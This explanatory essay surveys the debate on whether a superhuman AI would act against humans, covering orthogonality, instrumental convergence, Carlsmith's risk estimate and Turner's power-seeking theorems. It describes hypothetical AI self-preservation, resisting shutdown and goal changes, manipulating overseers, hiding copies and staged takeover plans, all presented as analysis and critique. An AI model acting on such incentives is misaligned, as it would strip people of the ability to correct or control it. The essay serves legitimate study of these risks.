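# Whether a superhuman general AI would pursue goals hostile to humans

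## What would it mean for a superhuman AI to be hostile?

A superhuman general AI, also called a superintelligence, is an AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain. Many researchers expect that almost any goal would give such a system reasons to act against human interests, because power and resources would help it achieve that goal. Some critics think this argument is weaker than it looks, and others think that trade, law and rival AIs would leave the system with little to gain from conflict with humans.

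The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) opens with that passage. Much of the debate since 1965 has been about whether such a machine would meet Good's condition.

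### The vocabulary

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual could, but they don't qualify either because they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that current models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but Bostrom's definition requires one system to be superhuman in nearly all of them.

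In this literature, an agent is roughly anything that has goals and beliefs about the world and does what it believes will best achieve its goals (as in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). A language model on its own is barely an agent, but it becomes more of one when software lets a user state an objective, has the model draw up a plan, and carries out the plan automatically.

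An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The standard example is Bostrom's AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wants steel and electricity only because paperclips require them. Instrumental goals matter here because an observer can sometimes guess them without knowing the final goal. For instance, staying in existence helps an agent achieve almost any goal.

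An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its designers or users intended, even if the difference is trivial. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned but not worrying. A dangerous system would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense. It might give far too little weight to humanity's loss of control over its own future (disempowerment), or it might value something else so much that it outweighs any such loss.

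The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop whoever holds it. A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, defines it as a lead large enough for complete world domination and adds that the advantage depends on the circumstances. A single modern armored division, with fuel and spare parts, might have conquered the world in the year 1000 but would decide very little against today's armies. Likewise, how far ahead an AI is depends on what everyone else has by then.

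### Hatred, indifference and opposition

Hardly anyone in the research literature relies on the idea, familiar from films, that a hostile machine would hate people. Hatred and resentment are traits of creatures with a particular evolutionary history, and Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to "liberate" itself.

Indifference is a more serious worry. Thorstad repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has induced tumors in every living human, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. It has no ill will toward them, but it gives their suffering no weight in its plan.

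If a doctor tries to shut the system down, it has a reason to outwit her, because it can cure nothing once it is off. This is strategic opposition, which Joe Carlsmith (2021) contrasts with a nuclear accident in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A power-seeking AI would use its greater intelligence to defeat the people who wanted to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith adds that the AI need not feel anything like "hatred", since it is enough that humans threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. Tarsney mentions the extreme case, in which the best way for the AI to secure its power might be to kill or enslave everyone who could challenge it later.

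The serious argument that a superhuman AI would be hostile is about indifference and strategic opposition. In this argument, "hostile" means acting against human interests for any reason, including one that has nothing to do with humans.

### Wouldn't a superintelligence know better?

The system in the cancer example might be clever enough to see, as many people expect, that it mustn't give everyone tumors, but it still might not care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence alone does not settle whether it would. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (Orthogonal means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are two axes at right angles, a possible mind can sit at nearly any point on the graph.) By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which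 a system could use to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as well as to cure cancer.

He allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also answered believers in objective morality. Even if there are moral facts, and fully grasping them moves anyone to act on them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

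Müller and Cannon think this answer uses "intelligence" in two senses. Humans would lose control only to a system with *general* intelligence, similar to human intelligence but greater. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. A generally intelligent being can also ask whether its goals are good, as people do. If the argument's two premises concern different kinds of intelligence, no conclusion about danger follows from them.

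Their illustration is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To threaten anyone, it must think beyond the board. It has to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But if those thoughts are within its reach, why not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing all humans would be bad? Müller and Cannon find no principled place to draw the line. (They do grant that a purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that they may have gone wrong somewhere.)

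The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI can think all of these thoughts but has no reason to be moved by them. If a paperclip maximizer is asked whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing the two, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer of them, so it declines. It would switch if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for doing so and threatened to smash it otherwise, but it would still be deciding by the number of paperclips. Similarly, if "bad" means "bad for my goal", the Go player has no grounds to accept that killing everyone is bad, all else being equal, and intelligence helps an agent avoid believing things that are false by its own standards.

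For moral insight to protect humanity, Häggström argues, three contested philosophical positions would have to hold together:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that discovers them is compelled to act on them.

He doubts the package but doesn't dismiss it, and he admits that his own reply is circular because it assumes that an AI can keep a fixed final goal, which the package would rule out. Even if all three of its claims are true, people might not like the result. If the true morality requires everyone to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence would have moral reasons to convert human bodies into matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

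Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange, though it depends heavily on his example. When people revise a goal on reflection, they usually do so in light of other things they care about. A man whose parents raised him to count sand might notice that he is bored, or that he misses his friends. The paperclip maximizer has no other goals to weigh against making paperclips. An AI with many competing values would be more like the man, and whether its reflection ended well for humans would depend on what those values were.

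A more recent objection, from biology, is that intelligence evolved to serve values, because an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) therefore calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", since they separate intelligence from values. That may be right about organisms, but the values an organism's intelligence serves are its own, and a superhuman AI with a built-in concern for its own survival would not obviously be safer.

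Still, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, criticizes people for moving from "an intelligent AI could have almost any goal" to "there is a substantial chance its goals will be unfriendly", and then to "its goals will almost certainly be unfriendly". Bostrom's arguments support the first claim but have almost no bearing on the other two. Nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Developers overwhelmingly want systems that don't wipe out the world, and how often they will succeed is an empirical question.

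### Carlsmith's six premises

To estimate how likely the danger is, Carlsmith broke it into six premises about the world by 2070. They concern systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since such a system may be mediocre at many other tasks.

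Each of his 2021 probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
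| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith would have raised by a percentage point or two to cover scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He called the numbers subjective and unstable. Because each is conditional on the earlier premises, a reader can update them separately. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled would multiply only Carlsmith's other four probabilities and get roughly 10%.

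People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a long chain of premises like this one tends to produce too low a final estimate. Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises in an appendix partly to check for this. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it is more like reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that view, safety requires many things to go right, and the estimate of risk would probably be higher.

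By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate of the risk by 2070 to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written as he was leaving for a job at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) said the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no time frame for that probability, so it isn't strictly an update of his earlier estimate. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine such odds. The estimates are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

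Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises concern hostility. The fourth is that misaligned systems would seek power, and the fifth is that this would scale to the disempowerment of humanity. He put the probability that both are true at 26%, assuming the first three are. His doubts about the fourth were that smaller incidents would serve as warnings, that the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and that companies have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is around six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of ending human control.

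One dispute about these premises is whether the incentive to seek power exists, and how strong it is. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but doubts that this always helps to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad objects that usefulness is not enough, because the AI would have to want power so badly, and care so little about the consequences, that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

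The other dispute is whether changes in the economy and society would remove the incentive. Carlsmith himself warned that the world in which such systems seek power would probably differ in important ways from the world of 2021. It would have better ways to detect and resist them, including other AIs, and it might contain other misaligned systems with different goals that could be competitors or allies. These differences affect whether a takeover, an AI's seizure of control over humanity's future, would succeed. They also affect whether a takeover would be worth attempting, because an AI that can trade, own property and rely on the law has more to lose than one whose only alternative is being switched off.

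## Why might an AI that bears humans no ill will act against them?

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would, unless designed very carefully, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources no matter who got hurt. Nobody would have to program these behaviors in, because each would help the robot play more chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

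He called such tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge, which the argument doesn't need. Most people file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

Bostrom's version of the argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, because these raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five: survival, keeping one's current goals, self-improvement, better technology and more resources.

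### Five goals that help with almost anything

An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to prove theorems both have a reason to survive. The theorem prover will prove more theorems next year if it is still running, whether or not it minds being shut down. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends. However, the work may not depend on a particular machine surviving. Software can move to other hardware or copy itself, so the theorem prover might let someone delete it if an exact copy would continue its work.

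Both AIs also have a reason to keep their goals because, as Häggström pointed out, an AI judges a proposed new goal by its current one. Even adding a goal can be a loss by that standard. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot refuses to start valuing checkers because it would then play less chess. But a system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one that nobody trusts might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

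Self-improvement is useful to an AI because the benefits last. If a theorem prover finds a better way to search for proofs, it can use that method on every later theorem. Omohundro expected an AI to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, for example, it might build a separate program to run the edited version.

He also expected an AI to remove its own inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can exploit him. Bostrom is less sure that an AI would do this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and intelligence uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock.

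The paperclip AI can make more paperclips if it has more steel or better technology. The theorem prover also needs resources, because its computers take metal, land and electricity. Neither AI has an obvious point at which to stop acquiring them. Even an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had nothing better to do with them. Bostrom argues that once self-replicating spacecraft exist, an AI could colonize much of the universe with a single successful launch.

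Of the five goals, resource acquisition probably depends most on circumstances. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition applies to an AI with no serious rivals. An AI that has no easy way to get resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find them not worth the effort. He adds that other powerful AIs would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

### From wanting resources to acting against humans

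So far, neither AI has a reason to harm anyone. People also want to live, keep their values and have more money, and most don't attack their neighbors. The danger in an AI having these goals is that, as Bostrom writes in a footnote, humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

Humans own power stations, factories and land that the AI could use, and it could also use the matter in their bodies. Humans can also switch the AI off or change its goals. And if they can build one superhuman AI, they can probably build another, which might use the same resources for a different goal. Whether this leads to conflict depends on further premises.

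| Step in the argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The AI wants to survive and keep its goals | Its goals concern the future, and it serves them better by staying around than by leaving the work to others |
| It wants more resources | They would help by more than they cost to get |
| It wants the resources that humans hold | Taking them is cheaper than buying them or finding others |
| It wants to disable the off switch | Humans might use the switch, and resisting them is a smaller risk to its goals than leaving the switch alone |
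| It wants to stop humans from building rivals | A rival would have different goals and enough ability to get in the way |
| It acts on these wants | It expects to succeed, and it doesn't care enough about humans, or about obeying them, to hold back |

An AI that could buy electricity more easily than it could take it by force would have no reason to fight. An AI that cared enough about people might see the advantages of disabling its off switch and still leave it alone. So instrumental convergence leads to conflict only when the AI also has misaligned goals and is in a situation where it would gain more from conflict than from avoiding it.

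An AI might turn against humans after a long period of good behavior. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and which cooperates with people because this gets more decimals calculated. If it ever expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, it will stop cooperating immediately. People would have been wrong to take its years of cooperation as evidence of goodwill, because it cooperated only while circumstances made that useful to its goal.

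Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would have reason to act against humans almost from the start. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a new superintelligence that cares about perhaps ten million strange things, none of which would be best fulfilled by happy, free humans. It wants to get these things reliably. All else equal, it therefore prefers a plan that takes a week to one that takes a hundred years, because less can go wrong. It also prefers plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

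Both preferences count against patient cooperation with humans, which is slow and gives people many chances to change their minds. The AI may also be in a hurry. Humans could build a rival at any time, and the rival might claim a share of the universe or destroy it, so the AI faces a deadline that it doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch what it might do:

- It avoids anything that would alarm people, and it hides copies of itself, for instance in a solar-powered trailer somewhere in a desert.
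- It hires people for small, innocent-looking jobs, none of whom know about the others, until it has factories and supply chains of its own.
- It takes away humans' ability to interfere with this infrastructure, including with nuclear weapons.
- It makes sure that nobody can build a competitor.

They don't think a balance of power among several superintelligences would prevent this. Once the superintelligences had agreed on how to divide resources, they would not want humans to create new ones that demanded a share.

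The weak point in this argument is the phrase "all else equal". Speed and control make a plan more reliable only if the plan doesn't also provoke resistance. If a one-week coup has a 10% chance of success, and cooperation has a 90% chance of getting the AI most of what it wants, an AI that values reliability should cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning is much more convincing for an AI so capable that a coup would almost certainly work, and whose preferences are so open-ended that it would much rather have the whole universe than a large share of it.

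They do expect AI to become that capable. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, gives some of the reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to outplaying every human in three days. This is good evidence that AI needn't stall at the human level, but weaker evidence that a takeover would be safe for the AI, since AlphaGo Zero could learn from an enormous number of practice games and nobody can practice on that many real takeovers.

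### The human veto as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to isolate the part of the argument that depends least on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI has a goal that will take time to achieve. For as long as it works on it, humans may switch it off, restrict it or give it a different goal. Clark calls this power a veto. Let *X* be how much of its goal the AI expects to achieve if nobody ever uses the veto, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the expected loss if so. The AI can then expect to achieve

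*X* − *vL*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theorem-proving AI would prove 1,000 theorems if nobody interfered, and that there is a 2% chance of somebody interfering, which would reduce the total by 500. People's ability to interfere then lowers the number it expects to prove by ten, to 990. The calculation would be the same if it were making paperclips.

The argument applies only if the AI needs to keep running, with the same goal, until the goal is achieved. Its goal must also be "settled", by which Clark means that the AI sees no value in human correction. If the theorem prover sometimes makes mistakes and expects its supervisors to catch them, their interventions might help it prove more theorems than they prevent, and it would want them to keep their veto. In earlier work on the "off-switch game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI that is unsure what its goal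 should be also has a reason to preserve its off switch, if it regards human decisions as good evidence about the right goal. Clark accepts this as the best reply to the argument, and only conjectures that settled goals will be the norm.

Even an AI with a settled goal has several options. It could put up with the veto, make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, influence the people who decide, escape to computers they don't control, or remove their power by force. A failed attempt at force would very likely get it switched off. Force could be a bad idea even if it were certain to succeed and used no resources. Suppose the theorem prover would prove 300 fewer theorems without the electricity and repairs that humans supply. Getting rid of humanity would then reduce its total from an expected 990 theorems to 700.

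Companies and employees, like AI systems, answer to people who can overrule them. They almost never overthrow those people, but they lobby, capture their regulators, withhold information and become too big to fail. Clark worries most about AI systems doing the same.

This worry extends to an AI whose final goal is human welfare. It could not achieve that goal by killing everyone, but it might manipulate the few people able to overrule it. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the AI just adds up everyone's welfare, and counts manipulation as a harm only to the people it manipulates, that harm would barely affect the total. That would change if the AI's goal gave weight to everyone's interest in keeping humans in charge.

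Clark also tested whether current models could work out the argument themselves. Clark gave eight models from eight companies the premises in neutral language, without a story or any of the paper's vocabulary, and asked what followed, with ten attempts planned for each model. In most of their answers, six of the eight concluded that the possibility of human intervention lowers the AI's expected success and therefore gives the AI a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Their reasoning did not depend on what the AI's goal was. The experiment shows that these models can follow the argument, but, as Clark says, it establishes nothing about any model's own goals.

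Clark makes a large concession in saying that the argument yields "an incentive, not a prediction". The human veto makes an AI's plans less likely to succeed, but the effect may be tiny, especially for a well-behaved AI that nobody has much reason to switch off. Hardware failures also make almost any plan less likely to succeed. Similarly, most drivers would prefer a road without speed cameras, but very few of them smash one. But acting against humans could become less risky for an AI over time. A more capable AI would depend less on human electricity and repairs, and it might spend years quietly weakening human oversight before it tried anything drastic.

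### Does the argument need a drive to dominate?

Several well-known scientists have thought that this line of reasoning confuses intelligence with ambition. In *We're told to fear robots*, a *Popular Science* extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compared it to the fear that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He wrote that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals because humans are products of natural selection, a competitive process, and that engineers could just as easily design an entirely altruistic intelligent system.

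The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence does not generate the drive for domination "any more than horns do". Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely solitary lives and the females don't seek dominance. They argued that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for them.

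Bostrom could agree with nearly all of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. He worries that an AI might take over the world to calculate pi.

In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Its best policy is to press the button. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the probability of coffee from 99% to 100%, and the model has no penalty for pressing it. The robot has "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions", only the goal of fetching coffee.

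In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answers that humans don't work this way, since someone asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo doubts that a system could come to care about survival only as a subgoal. He thinks it would need something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself.

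Mitchell is right that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone behave like Russell's robot. A person fetching your coffee has other things she wants, and she would lose most of them if she tried to seize the world's resources. The robot has no goal besides fetching the coffee, so it lacks that reason for restraint. Di Paolo may also be right about what it takes to care about survival for its own sake, but an AI can plan around an off switch without caring in that sense, just as a chess program can protect its king without caring about it.

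Zador had a different objection, that pressing the button might not be the best policy outside Russell's model. Humans would retaliate, perhaps with robots built specially to protect them. And if the coffee robot were so powerful that retaliation didn't matter, it would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can ever switch off. That is fair, but Zador still has a point about killing, because an AI with a reason to prevent a shutdown does not necessarily have a reason to kill people. Which method it would choose depends on the risks and drawbacks of each.

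LeCun relied more on good engineering. He argued that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish people would build a superintelligent machine without safeguards or a way to change its objective later. He compared this to cars without brakes, which would also kill people but which nobody builds. He has since proposed AI systems with built-in guardrails and, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, compares making them safe to making airplanes safe. Pinker likewise called the paperclip scenario self-refuting, because it requires people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it.

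Russell's best evidence against LeCun was LeCun's own remark that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximizing clicks once the side effects became clear. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and correct the mistake. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because the old system did nothing to stop them. Omohundro's argument implies that a more capable system might resist such a change.

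Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, facilitated the exchange and suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can solve the problem of misaligned goals, whereas Russell would not be, because the remaining 0.1% was an existential risk.

The AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made a more basic complaint in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought both sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy in a particular environment, given what people believe about the objectives an AI might have. Russell had described one simple case in which it is, and Zador had explained why real cases might differ, but neither had tried to work out how often seeking power is the best policy.

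## Do mathematical results show that most goals favour seeking power?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many simple mathematical environments, the best plan for most goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Critics accept the proofs but dispute what "most goals" means and whether much can be inferred from it about the goals a real AI would have.

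### States, rewards and power

Each environment is like a board game for one player. It has a finite set of states, like the squares on a board, and in each state the agent has some actions that take it to other states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects for every turn it spends there. For example, an agent whose goal is to play chess has high rewards in the states where it is playing chess.

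The agent also has a discount factor, *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a reward next turn compared with the same reward now. At *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten turns away is worth about 35% of an immediate one. When *γ* is very close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up rather than the route it takes. An optimal policy is a way of playing that collects the largest total discounted reward.

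Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. It has a reward like any other state, so an agent that gets its highest reward from shutdown will switch itself off.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in state *s*, they pick a reward function *R* at random, work out the most that an agent with this reward function could collect starting from *s*, and average the result over all the reward functions they might have picked:

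POWER(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × average of [*V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *γ*) is the most reward the agent could collect. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4, and with ninety-nine it is 0.99.

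The most powerful position isn't always the best one to move to. For example, a traveler might choose between flying to a hub with onward flights to Paris, Rome and Oslo and taking a quicker route through a small airport that serves only Paris and Rome. The hub gives her more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice only if Oslo is her favorite city. For the two-thirds of random goals that favor Paris or Rome, the small airport is better. Turner and colleagues include an example with this structure to show that their result is not true by definition.

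### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can count the ones that make an agent avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues instead take one reward function at a time and shuffle its rewards among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost will kill him, or go right and finish at either a cherry or an apple. If his goal gives the ghost 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he should go left. But there are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three endings, and in four of them a fruit gets the 10. So most versions of this goal favour staying alive, and the same is true for any three different numbers.

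One action is better than another "for most reward functions" if, in every such family of shuffled goals, at least as many members favor it as favor the alternative. An even split is enough. The theorems apply when one region of the board contains a copy of another, meaning that relabeling the states of the smaller region would give part of the larger one. For most reward functions, the larger region then gives the agent at least as much power as the smaller one. If the agent has no other way into either region, moving into the larger one also tends to be optimal.

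Another theorem covers very patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they have several others to choose from. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions a patient agent avoids it.

Suppose an agent can end up in four states: shut down, or running in the library, the workshop or the garden. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. If each assignment is a possible goal, three-quarters of these goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent could run in 99 places instead of three, 99% of goals would.

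These theorems assume that the agent plays perfectly, which no real AI does, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the assumption is unnecessary. They imagine an agent controlled by a dial with six settings. The agent goes to the ghost only on setting 1, so it survives on five settings out of six even though it isn't maximizing anything. In general, if every setting that leads to death can be changed into *n* different settings that lead to survival, and these changes never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Turner and Tadepalli call such an agent retargetable. They suspect that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to be able to use an AI for many different tasks.

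Turner and colleagues wrote that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet understood formally when an agent that seeks power tends to disempower others. They conjectured, however, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and thought it about 70% likely that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. These predictions go far beyond the theorems, which are about a single agent whose environment doesn't explicitly include other agents.

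### Counting sheep

Thorstad doesn't think the theorems support fears of a takeover, partly because the results depend on how someone divides the world into states.

Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with nine harmless "sleep" states, in each of which the AI does nothing but count, in a slightly different way. It can move freely among the nine but can never leave them. The AI could now end up in any of twelve states, so a random goal favors sleep nine times in twelve. Most goals favored staying active when there was one shutdown state, but most now favor going to sleep, even though a sleeping AI is about as harmless as one that is off.

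Thorstad calls the sleeping region Dreamland, and thinks it leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most AIs would go to Dreamland, there is an easy way to remove the threat: build a Dreamland and teach AIs about it. They could instead reply that a clever AI would see that the sleep states are much the same and value them about equally. But they showed that most goals favor avoiding shutdown by shuffling rewards among states as if any assignment were as good as any other, and this reply would no longer let them do that.

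The natural reply is that adding more ways to sleep doesn't make sleeping more attractive to an AI whose goal is about the world outside Dreamland. A paperclip maximizer, for example, makes no paperclips in any of the nine sleep states, so it can treat them as one state, but it might make many more paperclips in the workshop than in the library. I think this reply works, but it uses information about the AI's goal.

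By the same reasoning, the library and the garden may count as a single state for a paperclip maximizer if it can't make paperclips in either. Nobody can count the states that matter without knowing something about what the AI wants.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about the wrong behavior. They concern resistance to shutdown, which an AI could show without trying to disempower humanity, even though an AI that was trying to do so would probably resist too. Thorstad distinguishes the claims that power is useful to an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that it will do so to a catastrophic degree, and the theorems don't establish the last of these.

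The conjecture about resources might fill the gap, because an agent that wants to keep its options open might take everything it can, both to gain options and to stop humans from closing them off. Thorstad answers that getting rid of humans could also close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The formal definition of power doesn't help either, since it measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals might include something like saving the whales.

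This is a fair criticism of inferring from the theorems that an AI would take over, but it doesn't resolve Russell's worry about a machine that nobody can switch off.

### Goals that come from training

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual goals, so shuffled versions of those goals may be irrelevant to how it behaves. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers would make a crime his favorite option. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't raise the chance. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others, and Thorstad expects the same of an intelligent AI with reasonably good training.

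Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some shuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to include training in the model. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior during training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

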